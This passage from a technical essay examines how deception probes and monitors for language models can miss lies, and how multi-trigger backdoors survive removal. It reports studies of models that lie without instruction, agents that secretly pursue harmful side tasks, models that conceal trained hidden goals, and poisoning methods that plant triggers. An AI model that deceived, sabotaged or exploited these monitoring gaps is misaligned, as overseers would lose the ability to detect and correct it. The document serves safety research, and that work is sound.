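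In a small demonstration, a network with 500 hidden units learned to separate two interlocking crescents of points. When no straight line could separate the crescents, the network learned a curved boundary that used both coordinates. When the points were shifted slightly so that a line could just fit between the crescents, the network ignored the vertical coordinate. Longer training, weight decay, dropout and switching to Adam all failed to make the network use that coordinate, so Adam's advantage is not universal.

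Their remedy, spectral decoupling, penalizes large outputs instead of large weights, which keeps the network from classifying any example so confidently that the example stops contributing to training. They tested it on handwritten digits whose color matched the label in 80 to 90% of training images but only 10% of test images. The network classified 23.7% of the test images correctly after ordinary training and 68.4% after training with spectral decoupling. With spectral decoupling, it still learned color, but it also learned the digits' shapes.

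The penalty would not help a linear detector on the hundred transcripts. With it, every lie has the same ideal output, some finite number *k*, and every honest transcript has −*k*. The weights *c* = −*k*, *a* = 2*k* and *b* = 0 hit these targets exactly, so using B cannot improve the fit. With the colored digits, shape could improve the fit because color was sometimes wrong in training. Starvation explains why learning B is slow, but in the nested pattern the labels also give no reason to learn B at all.

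Psychologists had long known of a similar effect in animals. In the late 1960s, Leon Kamin trained rats to expect a shock after a noise, then presented the noise together with a light before the shock. The rats later showed little fear of the light alone, as though the noise had blocked them from learning about it. In 1972 Robert Rescorla and Allan Wagner explained blocking with a rule that changes a cue's strength in proportion to the difference between the actual outcome and the outcome predicted by all the present cues together, which is essentially a gradient step on squared error. If the noise already predicts the shock, the difference is near zero and the light gains almost no strength. But blocking is less dependable than textbooks suggest. In 2016 Elisa Maes and colleagues reported 15 failures to reproduce it, using procedures very similar or identical to published ones. The analogy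 may help with the mathematics, but it is weak evidence about what any particular learner will do.

### Which cue does the network learn?

In the running example, the network learns A faster because A is more common. In 2020 and 2021, several groups built datasets to find out what determines which cue a network learns when two cues are equally common and equally predictive.

In *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) measured a cue's simplicity by how many straight cuts are needed to separate the classes using that cue alone. Their simplest cue was a number that was positive for one class and negative for the other, so one cut was enough. In the complex cues, the two classes alternated in five or seven bands, which takes four or six cuts. Every cue predicted the label perfectly. After training, they scrambled one set of cues at a time across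 the test examples to see which ones the network had used.

Scrambling the simple cue reduced the networks' accuracy to chance, while scrambling all the complex cues had no effect. This held even with 249 complex cues and only one simple cue. The networks could learn the complex cues, since they reached 100% accuracy when the simple cue was missing.

The result also held for images. Each image showed a handwritten digit above a photograph, with a zero always paired with a car and a one always paired with a truck. Four standard architectures used only the digit, although one classified the photographs with 95.4% accuracy when trained on them alone.

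One more of their experiments is worse news for detectors. They added noise to the simple cue so that it predicted only 95% of labels, while each complex cue still predicted 100%. The networks still relied only on the simple cue and got about 95% of new examples right. Here the data did contain evidence in favor of the complex cues, and the networks failed to use it. A detector could therefore miss B even if its training data included a few transcripts with B alone. (Averaging several independently trained networks didn't solve the problem either, which is one motive for ensembles whose members must use different features.)

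Scimeca, Oh and colleagues (2021), in *Which Shortcut Cues Will DNNs Choose?*, made several cues vary together so that a network could learn the task from any of them. In pictures of simple shapes, each class had its own color, shape, size and orientation. They then tested the networks on pictures that mixed the cues, such as the color of one class with the shape of another. Three quite different architectures all relied on color, with accuracy near 100% when color defined the correct answer. When any other cue defined it, two of the three scored at the chance level of one third. On photographs of faces, the networks relied most on ethnicity, then gender, then age. These rankings barely changed over ten random starts. When the researchers removed color as a cue from the shape pictures, the networks used size instead.

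Their explanation is that far more settings of a network's weights implement a simple rule than a complicated one, so training is more likely to find a simple one. But the cues in the mixed pictures conflict, so the network has to choose between them, and a detector with A and B never faces that choice. The scrambling tests are more relevant here, because a network that had learned a backup cue would have kept some accuracy when it lost the first.

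Networks don't always learn the simplest cue, though. In *A Neural Anisotropic View of Underspecification in Deep Learning*, Ortiz-Jimenez, Modas and colleagues (2021) divided ordinary color photographs into two classes and added a fourth channel containing a faint pattern, which was enough for a linear rule to predict the label. A fully connected network always used the pattern, as a bias toward simplicity would predict. Two convolutional networks, the usual type for images, used it only when it pointed in a direction to which their outputs were sensitive before training. Otherwise they classified the photographs by their content, which required a far more complicated boundary and gave lower test accuracy.

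So which cue is easy to learn depends on the architecture and on how the input represents the cue. For a probe, this would matter much as input scale does under a penalty. It could determine which kind of lie the detector misses in the paired pattern, but the detector would still neglect B in the nested pattern.

### Would more data help?

More data can move a network from a simple cue to a complex one. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, worked out when this should happen by treating learning as compression. To send someone the labels of a dataset, we could send a rule for predicting them, plus corrections wherever the rule's predictions are off. A simple rule takes few bits to describe but may need many corrections. The total cost is

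bits to describe the rule + *N* × average bits of correction per example

where *N* is the number of training examples. The best rule is the one with the lowest total. Suppose a complex cue adds 2,000 bits to the rule and saves 0.1 bits of correction per example. It pays for itself once *N* is above 20,000.

Marty and colleagues tested this on handwritten digits with three cues: the digit's shape, its color, and a watermark at the edge of the image. As they added training images, networks switched from color to shape, which was harder to learn but predicted the label better. In another version of the experiment, networks later switched from shape to the watermarks, which predicted the label better still but required memorizing many patterns. The dataset sizes at which the networks switched closely matched the predicted sizes, with a correlation of 0.976.

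Adding the redundant cause to the rule saves no bits per example, because "flag A" already predicts every label in the nested data. The total saving stays at zero however large *N* becomes, so it can't offset even one extra bit of description. If even a small share of the transcripts had B alone, "A or B" would save bits on each of them, and in a large enough dataset the total saving would exceed the bits added by the longer rule.

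This argument assumes that "A or B" takes longer to describe than "A", which may be false for a probe. If the monitored model had a single internal signal for "I am saying something false" that was active in both kinds of lie, reading that signal could be the simplest rule available. A probe that learned that rule would catch goal-driven lies even though no label required it to. Whether this happens depends on how the monitored model represents lying, which we can't determine from the detector's training accuracy.

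## Have detectors in practice missed cases for this reason?

Some lie detectors that score well overall have missed nearly all lies of a particular kind. It is harder to tell whether a redundant cause explains any of these misses, because detectors can also miss lies that were rare in their training data or absent from it. In the most striking example, Hollinsworth and colleagues split their probe's test results by whether anyone had told the monitored model to lie.

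### Lies told without an instruction

The monitored models were two of Meta's open-weight Llama models, with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters. In each scenario, the model played an assistant that knew an awkward fact, such as a data breach, and someone asked it a related question. To get enough lies, the researchers usually added one of four instructions to the prompt, such as "Please be deceptive in your response." Some lies came from prompts without one.

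They measured the detector by its AUC (area under the curve, also written AUROC), which is the probability that a randomly chosen lie gets a higher score than a randomly chosen truthful response. Suppose three lies score 0.9, 0.8 and 0.3, and two truthful responses score 0.4 and 0.1. The lie has the higher score in five of the six possible pairs, so the AUC is 5/6, or about 0.83. A perfect detector has an AUC of 1, random guessing gives 0.5, and a detector below 0.5 tends to rank truthful responses above lies. AUC doesn't depend on where we set the threshold.

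On all lies together, the AUC was 0.94 for the smaller model and 0.98 for the larger one. For the split results, the researchers used a paired AUC, which compares each lie only with the truthful response to the same prompt, so that differences between scenarios don't affect the result. They also compared detectors trained on the monitored model's own responses with detectors trained on ones written by people or other AI systems.

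| Monitored model | Detector's training responses | Paired AUC, uninstructed lies |
|---|---|---|
| 8 billion parameters | the model's own | 0.61 |
| 8 billion parameters | written by others | 0.54 |
| 70 billion parameters | the model's own | 0.72 |
| 70 billion parameters | written by others | 0.53 |

The detector's paired AUC for instructed lies was between 0.90 and 1.00. At the threshold the researchers would use in deployment, it flagged only 9% of the smaller model's uninstructed lies and 2% of the larger model's.

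The pooled figure hid this because uninstructed lies were rare. If we compare every lie with the same set of truthful responses, the pooled AUC is the average of the AUCs for each kind of lie, weighted by how common each kind is. In the larger model's test set, 122 of 2,928 lies (4.2%) were uninstructed. A detector that was perfect on the other 95.8% and performed at chance on these would have a pooled AUC of 0.958 × 1 + 0.042 × 0.5 = 0.979, almost exactly what Hollinsworth and colleagues reported.

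This looks like the running example, with the instruction as A and some other motive as B, but the resemblance depends on the training data. If the detector was trained on uninstructed lies, its labels did depend on something other than the instruction, and its training data included the combination that the running example lacks.

Hollinsworth and colleagues don't state how many uninstructed lies were in the training data, and the two available clues give different estimates. In the test sets, 9.1% of the smaller model's lies and 4.2% of the larger model's were uninstructed, but their description of how they generated the responses implies a share of 27 to 29%. The detectors trained on the models' own responses had about 2,400 and 2,670 training examples. If each example supplied one lie, there were roughly 220 and 110 uninstructed lies at the lower shares, or between 650 and 770 at the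 higher shares. The training data almost certainly included some uninstructed lies, so they were probably rare rather than redundant.

Rarity alone might be enough to cause the failure. In the running example, the additive detector kept missing goal-driven lies until they made up 7 of 57 lies, or 12%. That threshold comes from a toy example with two inputs, so it is only a rough guide for a probe with thousands.

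Two other details make the study a poor fit for the nested pattern. The awkward fact was in every prompt, including those that the model answered truthfully, so the pressure to hide it wasn't a sufficient cause of lying. And the instruction to lie was in the prompt only while the model was writing, so the detector probably never had it as an input. The detector could instead learn the traces that the instruction left in the response, some of which are obvious. For example, one instructed lie about a failing shoe advertisement opens with a stage direction describing a nervous smile.

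Hollinsworth and colleagues don't take the result as strong evidence that the detector is broken, because the uninstructed lies were much subtler. In one scenario, explosives disguised as religious artifacts had passed through a logistics system's checkpoint, and a religious leader asked how safe the shipments were. The response labeled deceptive disclosed the explosives in nearly the same words as the truthful one, and the detector gave both a score of about 0.09. An AI judge had labeled these responses, and some of the labels may be wrong.

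### Kinds of lie that were absent from training

A probe trained only on instructed lies doesn't necessarily fail on uninstructed ones. In *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception*, Luikham (2026) built a separate dataset for each kind, using another 70-billion-parameter Llama model. For the first, Luikham instructed the model to deceive or to be honest. For the second, the prompts included an incentive to deceive but no instruction, and an AI judge sorted the responses.

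| Probe trained on | AUC on instructed lies | AUC on uninstructed lies |
|---|---|---|
| instructed lies | 1.000 | 0.918 |
| uninstructed lies | 0.999 | 0.981 |

The 0.918 is the best result from several choices of where in the text to read the activations, so it may be somewhat inflated. It is still far above the 0.53 to 0.72 in the earlier study. The difference may come partly from the lies, because Luikham filtered the responses and may have removed borderline cases.

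Instructed and uninstructed lies seem to share part of a signal, which may be why the probe transferred. A probe that learns the shared part can catch a kind of lie it was not trained on. For each dataset, Luikham computed the direction in which deception shifts the activations. The cosine between two directions is 1 if they are the same and 0 if they are at right angles. Between instructed and uninstructed lies, it was 0.52 for fabrications and 0.44 for omissions, compared with about 0.01 for unrelated directions.

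The shared part was not enough for a probe trained on instructed lies to reliably distinguish uninstructed fabrications, omissions and honest answers. The probe identified only 16% of uninstructed fabrications and 39% of uninstructed omissions. In the terms used earlier, B is absent from the training data, so this is ordinary distribution shift.

Probes transfer much less reliably across a wider range of lies. In *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) studied probes that learn from pairs of instructions. The monitored model is given the same true statement to complete twice, once after a prompt to be honest and once after a prompt to be deceptive, and the probe learns to distinguish the two cases using the model's activations. The researchers trained 2,000 such probes and found that the wording of the two prompts accounted for 70.6% of the variation in performance.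 The choice of layer and training facts each accounted for less than 3%.

They then wrote prompts for 16 types of deception, including bluffing, concealment and lying under pressure, and tested the probes on ten datasets. The standard prompts gave an average AUC of 0.689. The best single replacement raised this by 0.032. Choosing the best type-specific probe for each dataset raised it by 0.108, to 0.797, but the researchers chose after seeing the test results, so this figure is an upper bound. In synthetic tests, matching the probe to a type of deception known in advance often helped. On one dataset of lies told under pressure, the standard probe had an AUC of 0.374, and a probe trained with prompts about dishonesty under pressure reached 0.697.

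The probes' inputs did contain the information needed for detection. When Natarajan and colleagues trained a probe on part of each dataset, its AUC on the rest was at least 0.993 for nine of the ten datasets. Moustafa, Feser and Mai (2026), in *Beyond Liars' Bench*, found a similar gap with a 24-billion-parameter Mistral model. On a test set of hazardous questions where the model falsely denies knowing the answer, a logistic-regression probe trained on other data had an AUC of 0.13, while a probe trained on half of the set reached 0.95 on the other half. More flexible probes were no better on average than the linear one.

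These failures also come from distribution shift, because the training data did not include the relevant kinds of lie. But the results do show that a detector can miss a lie even when the activations contain enough information to catch it, which matters for redundant causes.

Broader training data can close much of the gap. In *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) assembled 163,016 transcripts from 28 families of examples, covering many topics and ways of getting a model to lie. They also used larger probes that read several layers and many words at once. On SHADE-Arena, a set of office-like tasks in which an AI agent secretly pursues a harmful side task, their best probe had an AUC of 0.987, compared with 0.977 for the strongest monitor that read only the agent's actions. On BashArena, a similar test using computer administration tasks, the figures were 0.980 and 0.976.

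Another of their tests is more informative about missing causes. They took two models that developers had trained to have different hidden goals. Both models denied having one of these goals, so one model was lying and the other was telling the truth. The denials had the same structure, and nothing in the text could reveal which was the lie. A probe reading the activations had an AUC of 0.995, catching 94% of the lies with 3% false positives. Its training set consisted of falsehoods that contradict a well-known fact or something stated in the transcript, so it had not trained on this kind of lie. Cooney and colleagues had earlier found probes ineffective on hidden goals of this sort.

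This is the best evidence that detectors needn't miss a cause just because it was never labeled separately. It has two limits. First, the agent in SHADE-Arena and BashArena was prompted to pursue the side task, so those results are weak evidence about sabotage without an instruction. Second, the training set was built to avoid the gaps that make a cause redundant. In most families, for example, the model gives an honest or deceptive answer, then responds honestly or deceptively to a follow-up question such as "Did you answer accurately?" All four combinations occur, so neither an earlier lie nor a fixed "yes" alone predicts the label. Hollinsworth and colleagues also note that the data are largely artificial and that only 5.5% of the transcripts include any of the model's reasoning.

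### Detectors that learned a cue instead

Some detectors fail because they rely on something that has no part in producing lies. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) looked for such shortcuts in eight existing probes. They collected 8,916 responses to factual questions from three models. The models answered both as an ordinary assistant and as one of 15 characters with false beliefs, such as a flat-earther or a medieval physician.

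At first, most of the probes separated the true and false answers well. But every false answer followed a prompt that set up a character, and every true answer followed the ordinary prompt, so a probe could separate them using the prompt alone. Several of the probes had been trained on data with the same flaw. The researchers repeated the test with both true and false answers following the character prompt.

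They also built a test in which the true answer disobeys an instruction and the false answer obeys it. The model has to add 7 and 6 and put the result in square brackets. The correct answer appears as "(13)" and the wrong one as "[11]". These are the AUCs for four of the probes on the larger Llama model:

| What the probe trained on | Each answer after its own prompt | Both after the character's prompt | True answer disobeys |
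|---|---|---|---|
| True statements after "be honest" or "be dishonest" | 0.86 | 0.44 | 0.17 |
| Answers about cities, followed by "Did you lie?" | 0.90 | 0.33 | 0.14 |
| Truthful and deceptive answers to the same prompt | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.03 |
| Simple facts, including some where the prompt demands a false answer | 0.98 | 0.98 | 1.00 |

The third probe is the type used in the study of uninstructed lies. Its training prompts did not reveal the label, which probably explains why it kept working when both answers shared a prompt. But it still treated disobedience as a sign of lying and almost always ranked the wrong sum as more truthful.

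The last row is the researchers' own probe. They designed its training data to break the link between truth and obedience, so its perfect score on the final test is expected. Its results with the characters are better evidence because it had not trained on any. Whether a model playing a flat-earther "lies" is debatable, but von Klinski and colleagues count a statement as a lie if it contradicts what the model would say as an ordinary assistant. On another model, Google's Gemma 4, the "Did you lie?" probe passed all three of their tests for specific shortcuts but had an AUC of only 0.171 when the answers shared a character's prompt. There are probably shortcuts that nobody has identified yet.

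The wording of a response can also be a shortcut. *The Geometry of Lies* (Al Zami, Shanaz et al., 2026) examined the same kind of lie on which the Mistral probe had failed, where a model denies hazardous knowledge. For the larger Llama model, 125 of the 139 lies were denials of knowledge, and checking whether the response was a denial, without reading any activations, gave an AUC of 0.916. The researchers then kept only the responses that consisted of the sentence "I do not know the answer", which left 78 lies and 112 honest answers. On these, detectors based on how the model acts when it plays deceptive characters did no better than random directions in the activations.

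They had more success by measuring knowledge directly. They wrote 60 questions that the model could answer and 60 that nobody could, put the same denial after each, and used the average difference in activations between the two sets as a direction. This direction separated lies from identically worded honest answers on two of four models, narrowly on a third, and not on the fourth. Finding it required no examples of lies, so the method did not need labels that depended on the right cause.

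*Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner, Dunnmon and colleagues, 2020) describes an older, well-known case, in which a network looked for collapsed lungs in chest X-rays. Doctors treat a collapsed lung by inserting a tube called a chest drain, and about 80% of the positive cases in the test set already had one. The network's AUC was 0.87 overall, 0.94 for patients with a drain and 0.77 for those without. A missed diagnosis is most dangerous for patients without a drain, because they have not been treated.

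As with the uninstructed lies, the overall figure was respectable even though performance was poor on a minority of cases that mattered. But a drain treats a collapsed lung and does not cause the collapse, so the network had learned a shortcut.

### Two features that always occur together

In an August 2026 experiment, researchers trained classifiers on text in which two features always occurred together, to find out which of the two a classifier learns. They used 37 features, including language, tone, the presence of computer code, lying, harmful advice and sycophancy (agreeing with a user who is wrong).

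In one pairing, every training passage in class X was computer code with Spanish text, and every one in class Y was English prose. This is the paired pattern, since either feature alone predicts every label. The researchers then tested the classifier on Spanish prose and on English text with code. It put the Spanish prose in class X, which showed that it had learned to detect the language rather than the code.

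They could build 663 such pairs and trained on each in both directions (Spanish with code, then Spanish with prose), for a total of 1,326 pairings. An AI model wrote the passages, and another checked that each had the intended features. The classifiers used Qwen3-1.7B, a small language model from Alibaba. For some, the researchers retrained the whole model to give the label (fine-tuning). Others were linear probes on the original model's activations.

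For each pairing, they measured how strongly the classifier favored one feature over the other in the separated cases. The unit was the natural logarithm of the odds, so a margin of 5 means odds of about 150 to 1. They found that each feature could be given a single number, its strength, such that

margin of feature 1 over feature 2 ≈ strength of feature 1 − strength of feature 2

These strengths work much like chess ratings. When fitted without a given pair, they predicted that pair's winner 92.4% of the time for fine-tuned classifiers and 96.5% for probes.

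Lying, harmfulness and sycophancy were among the weakest features, while language and "leetspeak", which replaces letters with digits, were among the strongest. A detector for lying would therefore probably learn almost any other feature that accompanied every lie in its training data. Making the lies more blatant didn't help much. One passage attributed the tides to clockwork engines that an emperor had installed under the Atlantic in 1812. A classifier trained on data where lying always came with an emotional tone gave odds of about 270 to 1 that this unemotional passage was truthful. On average, exaggerating the weaker feature shifted the margin by 3.7 for fine-tuned classifiers and 0.22 for probes, compared with typical margins of 5 to 20.

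For probes, a feature's strength closely followed how far it shifted the model's average activations. A short calculation explains this. Let feature 1 shift the activations by a vector **u** and feature 2 by a vector **v**, so that one class is centered at **u** + **v** and the other at −**u** − **v**. A heavily penalized probe points roughly along the line between these centers, in the direction **u** + **v**. A separated case, with feature 1 present and feature 2 reversed, is at **u** − **v**, and its score is

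(**u** + **v**) · (**u** − **v**) = |**u**|² − |**v**|²

The score is positive if **u** is longer, so the probe follows whichever feature produces the larger shift. Likewise, the earlier ridge regression detector, trained on the paired pattern, caught B alone only if B's scale *s* was greater than 1. The feature-strength experiment shows the same effect in a real language model's activations.

When the prompt described the intended feature, fine-tuned classifiers shifted toward using it in the large majority of cases. With a 27-billion-parameter model, they did so even for lying. Probes barely shifted, though their inputs included the same description. The description changed the model's answer without much changing how the model represented the passage. A developer who suspects a gap in the training set therefore has a reason to prefer a fine-tuned detector to a probe.

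One variation comes close to the nested pattern, although the researchers had a different purpose. They added a third group of passages in which the two features came apart, labeled them according to the weaker feature, and tested on the fourth combination. Call the weaker feature A and the stronger one B, and suppose the third group has A only. The training data then contain "neither" with one label and "A only" and "both" with the other, and B never occurs alone. (If the third group has B only, swapping the names of the classes gives the same structure.)

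The classifier ignored B in 69% of cases, which the researchers counted as success because that was their goal. If B had been a second sufficient cause, each of those successes would have been a missed detection. In the other 31%, the classifier still responded to B when it occurred alone. It did so consistently when B was stronger than A by more than about 12.7, and mostly when A was a feature such as lying. So a classifier may keep a redundant cue if it is much more prominent than the other one. B was always the stronger feature here, and the classifier would probably ignore a weaker B more often.

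The researchers say that AI systems ran most of the experiments and that nobody reviewed the code in detail. They think it more likely than not that at least one of their conclusions is wrong, but that the overall story has about an 80% chance of being correct. They worry most about the process that generated the passages, which they only spot-checked. In other runs, about 40% of fine-tuned classifiers trained on two features of nearly equal strength learned neither feature and gave the same answer to almost everything.

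Even if all the results hold up, they concern features of a text, not causes of behavior. Using Spanish, for example, doesn't cause anyone to write code. The main experiment shows how a detector comes to rely on either a wanted feature or a shortcut when the labels can't separate them.

### What nobody has tested

To show that a detector missed lies because their cause was redundant, researchers would need to know which causes were present in every training transcript. None of these studies recorded that. Hollinsworth and colleagues recorded whether the model was instructed to lie but not what else might have led it to lie. Luikham separated instructions from incentives but did not study transcripts that had both.

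They would also need to compare two detectors trained on the same number of transcripts containing the incentive. The incentive would always come with an instruction in one training set, but only sometimes in the other. If both detectors were then tested on the same lies told for the incentive alone, neither the rarity nor the novelty of the incentive could explain a difference in their results, because it appeared equally often in both training sets. A third detector, trained without the incentive, would show whether training on it only alongside an instruction is any better than not training on it at all.

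This test would require only a modest extension of Luikham's datasets, adding incentives to some of the prompts that already contain an instruction. The detector might generalize through the shared signal for lying, as it mostly did when the incentive was absent from training, or the instruction might be so easy to detect that the detector learns little else.

All the studies also used detectors built for research. None examined the labels used to train a monitor that a company runs on its own AI systems, so it is unknown how often the training sets for such monitors contain redundant causes.

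## What changes when any one of several backdoor triggers is enough?

A backdoor is a hidden behavior that a model acquires in training and shows only when its input contains a particular cue, called a trigger. For instance, someone could train an assistant to lie only when the prompt contains a certain nonsense word. Researchers rarely know everything that might have caused a natural lie, but they choose a backdoor's triggers themselves, so they know which triggers each transcript contains and can produce a transcript with B alone whenever they need one.

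With a disjunctive trigger, the model follows the rule "A or B", so either part is enough to cause the behavior, as with the lying assistant. With a composite trigger, the rule is "A and B", so the behavior requires both. Only a disjunctive trigger can contain a redundant cause, because the parts of a composite trigger are not sufficient on their own. *Lethe* (2025) uses the term "multi-trigger" for backdoors that need every trigger at once, while other studies use it for triggers that each work alone.

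To create a composite trigger, which requires every part to be present, researchers have to keep the model from responding to any one part alone. In *Composite Backdoor Attacks Against Large Language Models*, Huang, Zhao and colleagues (2023) put one trigger word in the instruction and another in the text it applied to. They warn that a model trained only on examples with both words may start to respond to either, so they added examples with only one of the words and a normal answer. Comparing these with the two-word examples shows that each word is necessary. On one dataset, the backdoor in a 7-billion-parameter Llama model then activated every time both words were present and less than 2.06% of the time when it should not have. *MetaBackdoor* (2026) likewise used all four combinations to teach a model to require both a code word and a long input, and notes that the code word can otherwise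 dominate the weaker length cue.

### Where the model's response to B comes from

The monitored model can misbehave when B occurs alone even if B never occurs alone in the detector's training data, because the model and the detector learn from different data. For example, an experimenter could train the model on lies with only A and on lies with only B, so that it learns to lie when either trigger is present, then give the detector no transcripts with B alone.

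The model may also have generalized to B. If its own training data contained the two triggers only together, "A or B" and "A and B" fit those data equally well, so we can't tell from them what the model will do with B alone.

The experiments closest to this case suggest that a model with several triggers often responds to each one alone, but unreliably. In *Multi-Trigger Poisoning Amplifies Backdoor Vulnerabilities in LLMs*, Sivapiromrat, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model to give a wrong label to any text containing the name "James Bond". The full name produced that label 86.8% of the time, "James" alone 42.7% and "Bond" alone 40.8%. An unrelated name produced it about 20% of the time because of the model's ordinary errors.

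These figures fit neither simple rule. If the two words acted independently, "James" would change about 28% of the answers that would otherwise be right, and "Bond" about 26%. Using both words would leave 0.80 × 0.716 × 0.74, or about 42%, of the answers right, so the full name would work 58% of the time. It worked much more often than that, so the model had learned something about the combination as well as about each word. Reversing the order of the words also weakened the effect.

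Two halves of a name are not quite two triggers, so a closer test is the one Li, He and colleagues (2024) ran on image classifiers in *Shortcuts Everywhere and Nowhere*. They put four visual triggers on the same training images, then tested some of them separately. Early in training, a photo filter alone worked 96.7% of the time and a slight warping of the image alone worked 45.8% of the time. By the end, those rates had fallen to 52.9% and 21.4%, while the combination worked at least 90% of the time. The logistic regression in the running example also responded to B alone at first and later stopped, but the fading may have a different cause in the image classifiers. The triggers were also not equally visible, because Li and colleagues blended each new trigger over the previous ones at 25% strength, which left the first at about 11%.

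The way to find out which rule a model follows is to measure its behavior with neither trigger, with each alone and with both. The condition with neither is easy to forget. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to Train Your Model Organism*, give guidance on building models with deliberately installed behaviors. They point out that a high rate of the behavior with the trigger present is not enough, because the model may have learned to behave that way all the time. They therefore also measure the rate on matched inputs without the trigger. With two triggers, the results would read as follows:

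| Neither | A only | B only | Both | What the model learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| rare | common | common | common | "A or B", a disjunctive trigger |
| rare | rare | rare | common | "A and B", a composite trigger |
| rare | common | rare | common | "A" |
| common | common | common | common | the behavior without any trigger |

In the third row, B does nothing, so a detector that ignores it makes no mistake. If the model responds to B only some of the time, as with "Bond", a fair test should count only the transcripts in which the model misbehaved.

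### Ten triggers in one network

Li and colleagues mainly wanted to find out what happens when several attackers, or one attacker with several triggers, tamper with the same training data. They used ten kinds of trigger, including a single altered pixel, a small checkerboard patch and a faint pattern over the whole image. In the parallel setting, they put each trigger on a separate set of training images. In the sequential setting, they installed the triggers one after another through further training. They stacked triggers on the same images only in the hybrid setting.

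Triggers installed in parallel hardly interfered with one another. When all ten led to the same wrong label, they worked 98.5% of the time on average across four architectures. On one of these architectures, the average was 97.95%, compared with 97.96% for networks that each had a single trigger. Accuracy on ordinary images barely changed, at 92.9% instead of 93.1%. Sivapiromrat and colleagues found a similar result in language models. When they trained three triggers together, each one's success rate was within about two percentage points of its rate when trained alone. So a network can easily learn a disjunctive trigger if each part appears separately in its training data.

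Later training can stop a trigger from working. In the sequential setting, the single-pixel trigger fell from 92% to 41% after the researchers installed the checkerboard, and to 2% after the next trigger. The checkerboard dropped to 45% at one point and returned to 100% when they installed a trigger that produces similar pixels. The results of testing each trigger alone therefore apply only to the version of the model that was tested.

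Neural Cleanse, a defense designed for a single trigger, looks for the smallest change that would push images into each class and flags a class if that change is unusually small. It and three other single-trigger defenses did well when all ten triggers shared one target label, which is the disjunctive case. They did much worse when the triggers led to many different labels, because no single class stood out.

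Detecting that a network has a backdoor is easier than removing every trigger. Li and colleagues applied five removal methods to a network whose ten triggers shared a target, giving each method 500 clean images to work with. The table shows how often some of the triggers still worked afterwards:

| Removal method | Checkerboard patch | Wave pattern | Input-dependent trigger | Average of all ten | Accuracy on clean images |
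|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 99% | 97% | 98% | 94% |
| Fine-tuning | 28% | 99% | 98% | 80% | 91% |
| Fine-pruning | 23% | 88% | 97% | 65% | 83% |
| Attention distillation | 13% | 48% | 68% | 31% | 86% |
| Adversarial neuron pruning | 1% | 43% | 8% | 10% | 85% |
| Anti-backdoor model | 15% | 27% | 29% | 24% | 90% |

A developer who knew only about the checkerboard would see fine-tuning cut its success rate from 100% to 28% and might conclude that the repair had mostly worked, even though the other two triggers in the table would still work almost every time. Li and colleagues did not test the removal methods on networks with one trigger each, so some of these differences may come from how hard each trigger is to remove on its own. In preliminary tests, combining two kinds of defense reduced the success rate to 3% or less.

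### What remains after the known trigger stops working

A backdoor can also respond to inputs that nobody planned as triggers. In *Poisoned classifiers are not only backdoored, they are fundamentally broken*, Sun, Agarwal and Kolter (2020) found substitute triggers that worked on backdoored image classifiers, without access to the original trigger or training data. This weakens the main advantage of backdoors as a test, because the experimenter may not know every sufficient cause.

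*Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor* (2026) tests whether such alternative triggers still work after a defender has disabled the original. Abad, Franch and colleagues measured how the original trigger shifts a network's internal activations on average. They then searched for small pixel changes to each test image that produce a similar shift and the backdoor's target label. They did this on networks repaired with BAN, a recent defense, or with attention distillation. The networks sorted images into ten classes, so a trigger with no effect would produce the target label about 10% of the time.

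| Original trigger | After BAN: original | After BAN: alternative | After distillation: original | After distillation: alternative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White patch | 12% | 81% | 9% | 63% |
| Warping | 9% | 82% | 10% | 68% |
| Blended picture | 9% | 87% | 8% | 79% |
| Input-dependent | 21% | 74% | 10% | 85% |

Training a network to ignore the alternative triggers did not solve the problem either. On one architecture, a new search for triggers after this training still succeeded on 95 to 99% of images for three of the four backdoors. For the fourth, which was input-dependent, the success rate fell to 10%.

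Abad and colleagues give an argument, though not the proof their abstract claims, that alternative triggers exist and are an inevitable result of backdoor training. They assume that a trigger keeps working under most small disturbances, which immediately implies that near-copies of the original also work. For patterns that look different, they offer a plausible geometric interpretation, in which a network compresses images into far fewer features, so many different pixel changes should cause the same internal shift.

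Small, carefully computed pixel changes can also fool networks without a backdoor, and Abad and colleagues do not report how often their guided search succeeds on such a network, so we can't tell how much of the 63 to 87% depends on the backdoor. They concede that an ordinary targeted attack might produce the target label in a way unrelated to the backdoor, and they designed the guided search to avoid this. But the direction it follows could still partly reflect ordinary features of the target class. Each alternative trigger is also computed for one image, so it isn't a cue that would turn up by itself in normal use.

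Evidence from image generators is easier to interpret because the researchers planted the second route. Concept erasure changes a generator so that it no longer produces certain content, such as a celebrity's face. Braun, Grebe and colleagues (2026), in *Erased but Not Forgotten*, first linked an unrelated trigger to the face, so that either the celebrity's name or the trigger would produce it. They then applied six erasure methods, three of which search for other routes to the same content. In the worst cases, the trigger still produced the erased face 82.5% of the time and erased objects 94.4% of the time. Here the name is A and the planted trigger is B, and a defender who works only on A can leave B intact.

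Removing one trigger sometimes disables others, though. *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization* (Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues, 2026) studied language models with eight backdoors, each with its own behavior, such as switching to French or writing in capitals. The researchers trained each model to ignore one trigger and then tested the rest. In an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, removing the German backdoor or either of the two that changed letter case also suppressed the French one. The same amount of training on ordinary text did not suppress it. Two backdoors that made the model print a fixed sentence mostly survived the removal of the other kinds.

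Bouger and colleagues also compared how much each removal changed different parts of the network. Removing one backdoor tended to suppress another when the pattern of changes was close to the pattern from removing the other backdoor directly. Across four models, the distance between the two patterns had an average rank correlation of 0.88 to 0.95 with the other backdoor's remaining success.

This is encouraging for a defender who knows only A, but the experiment did not include two triggers for the same behavior. All eight triggers also had the same form, three unusual words in a row, and Bouger and colleagues acknowledge that the models may simply have learned to ignore such odd phrases. The ten image triggers were much more varied, which may be one reason only some of them survived.

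### Triggers that nobody planted

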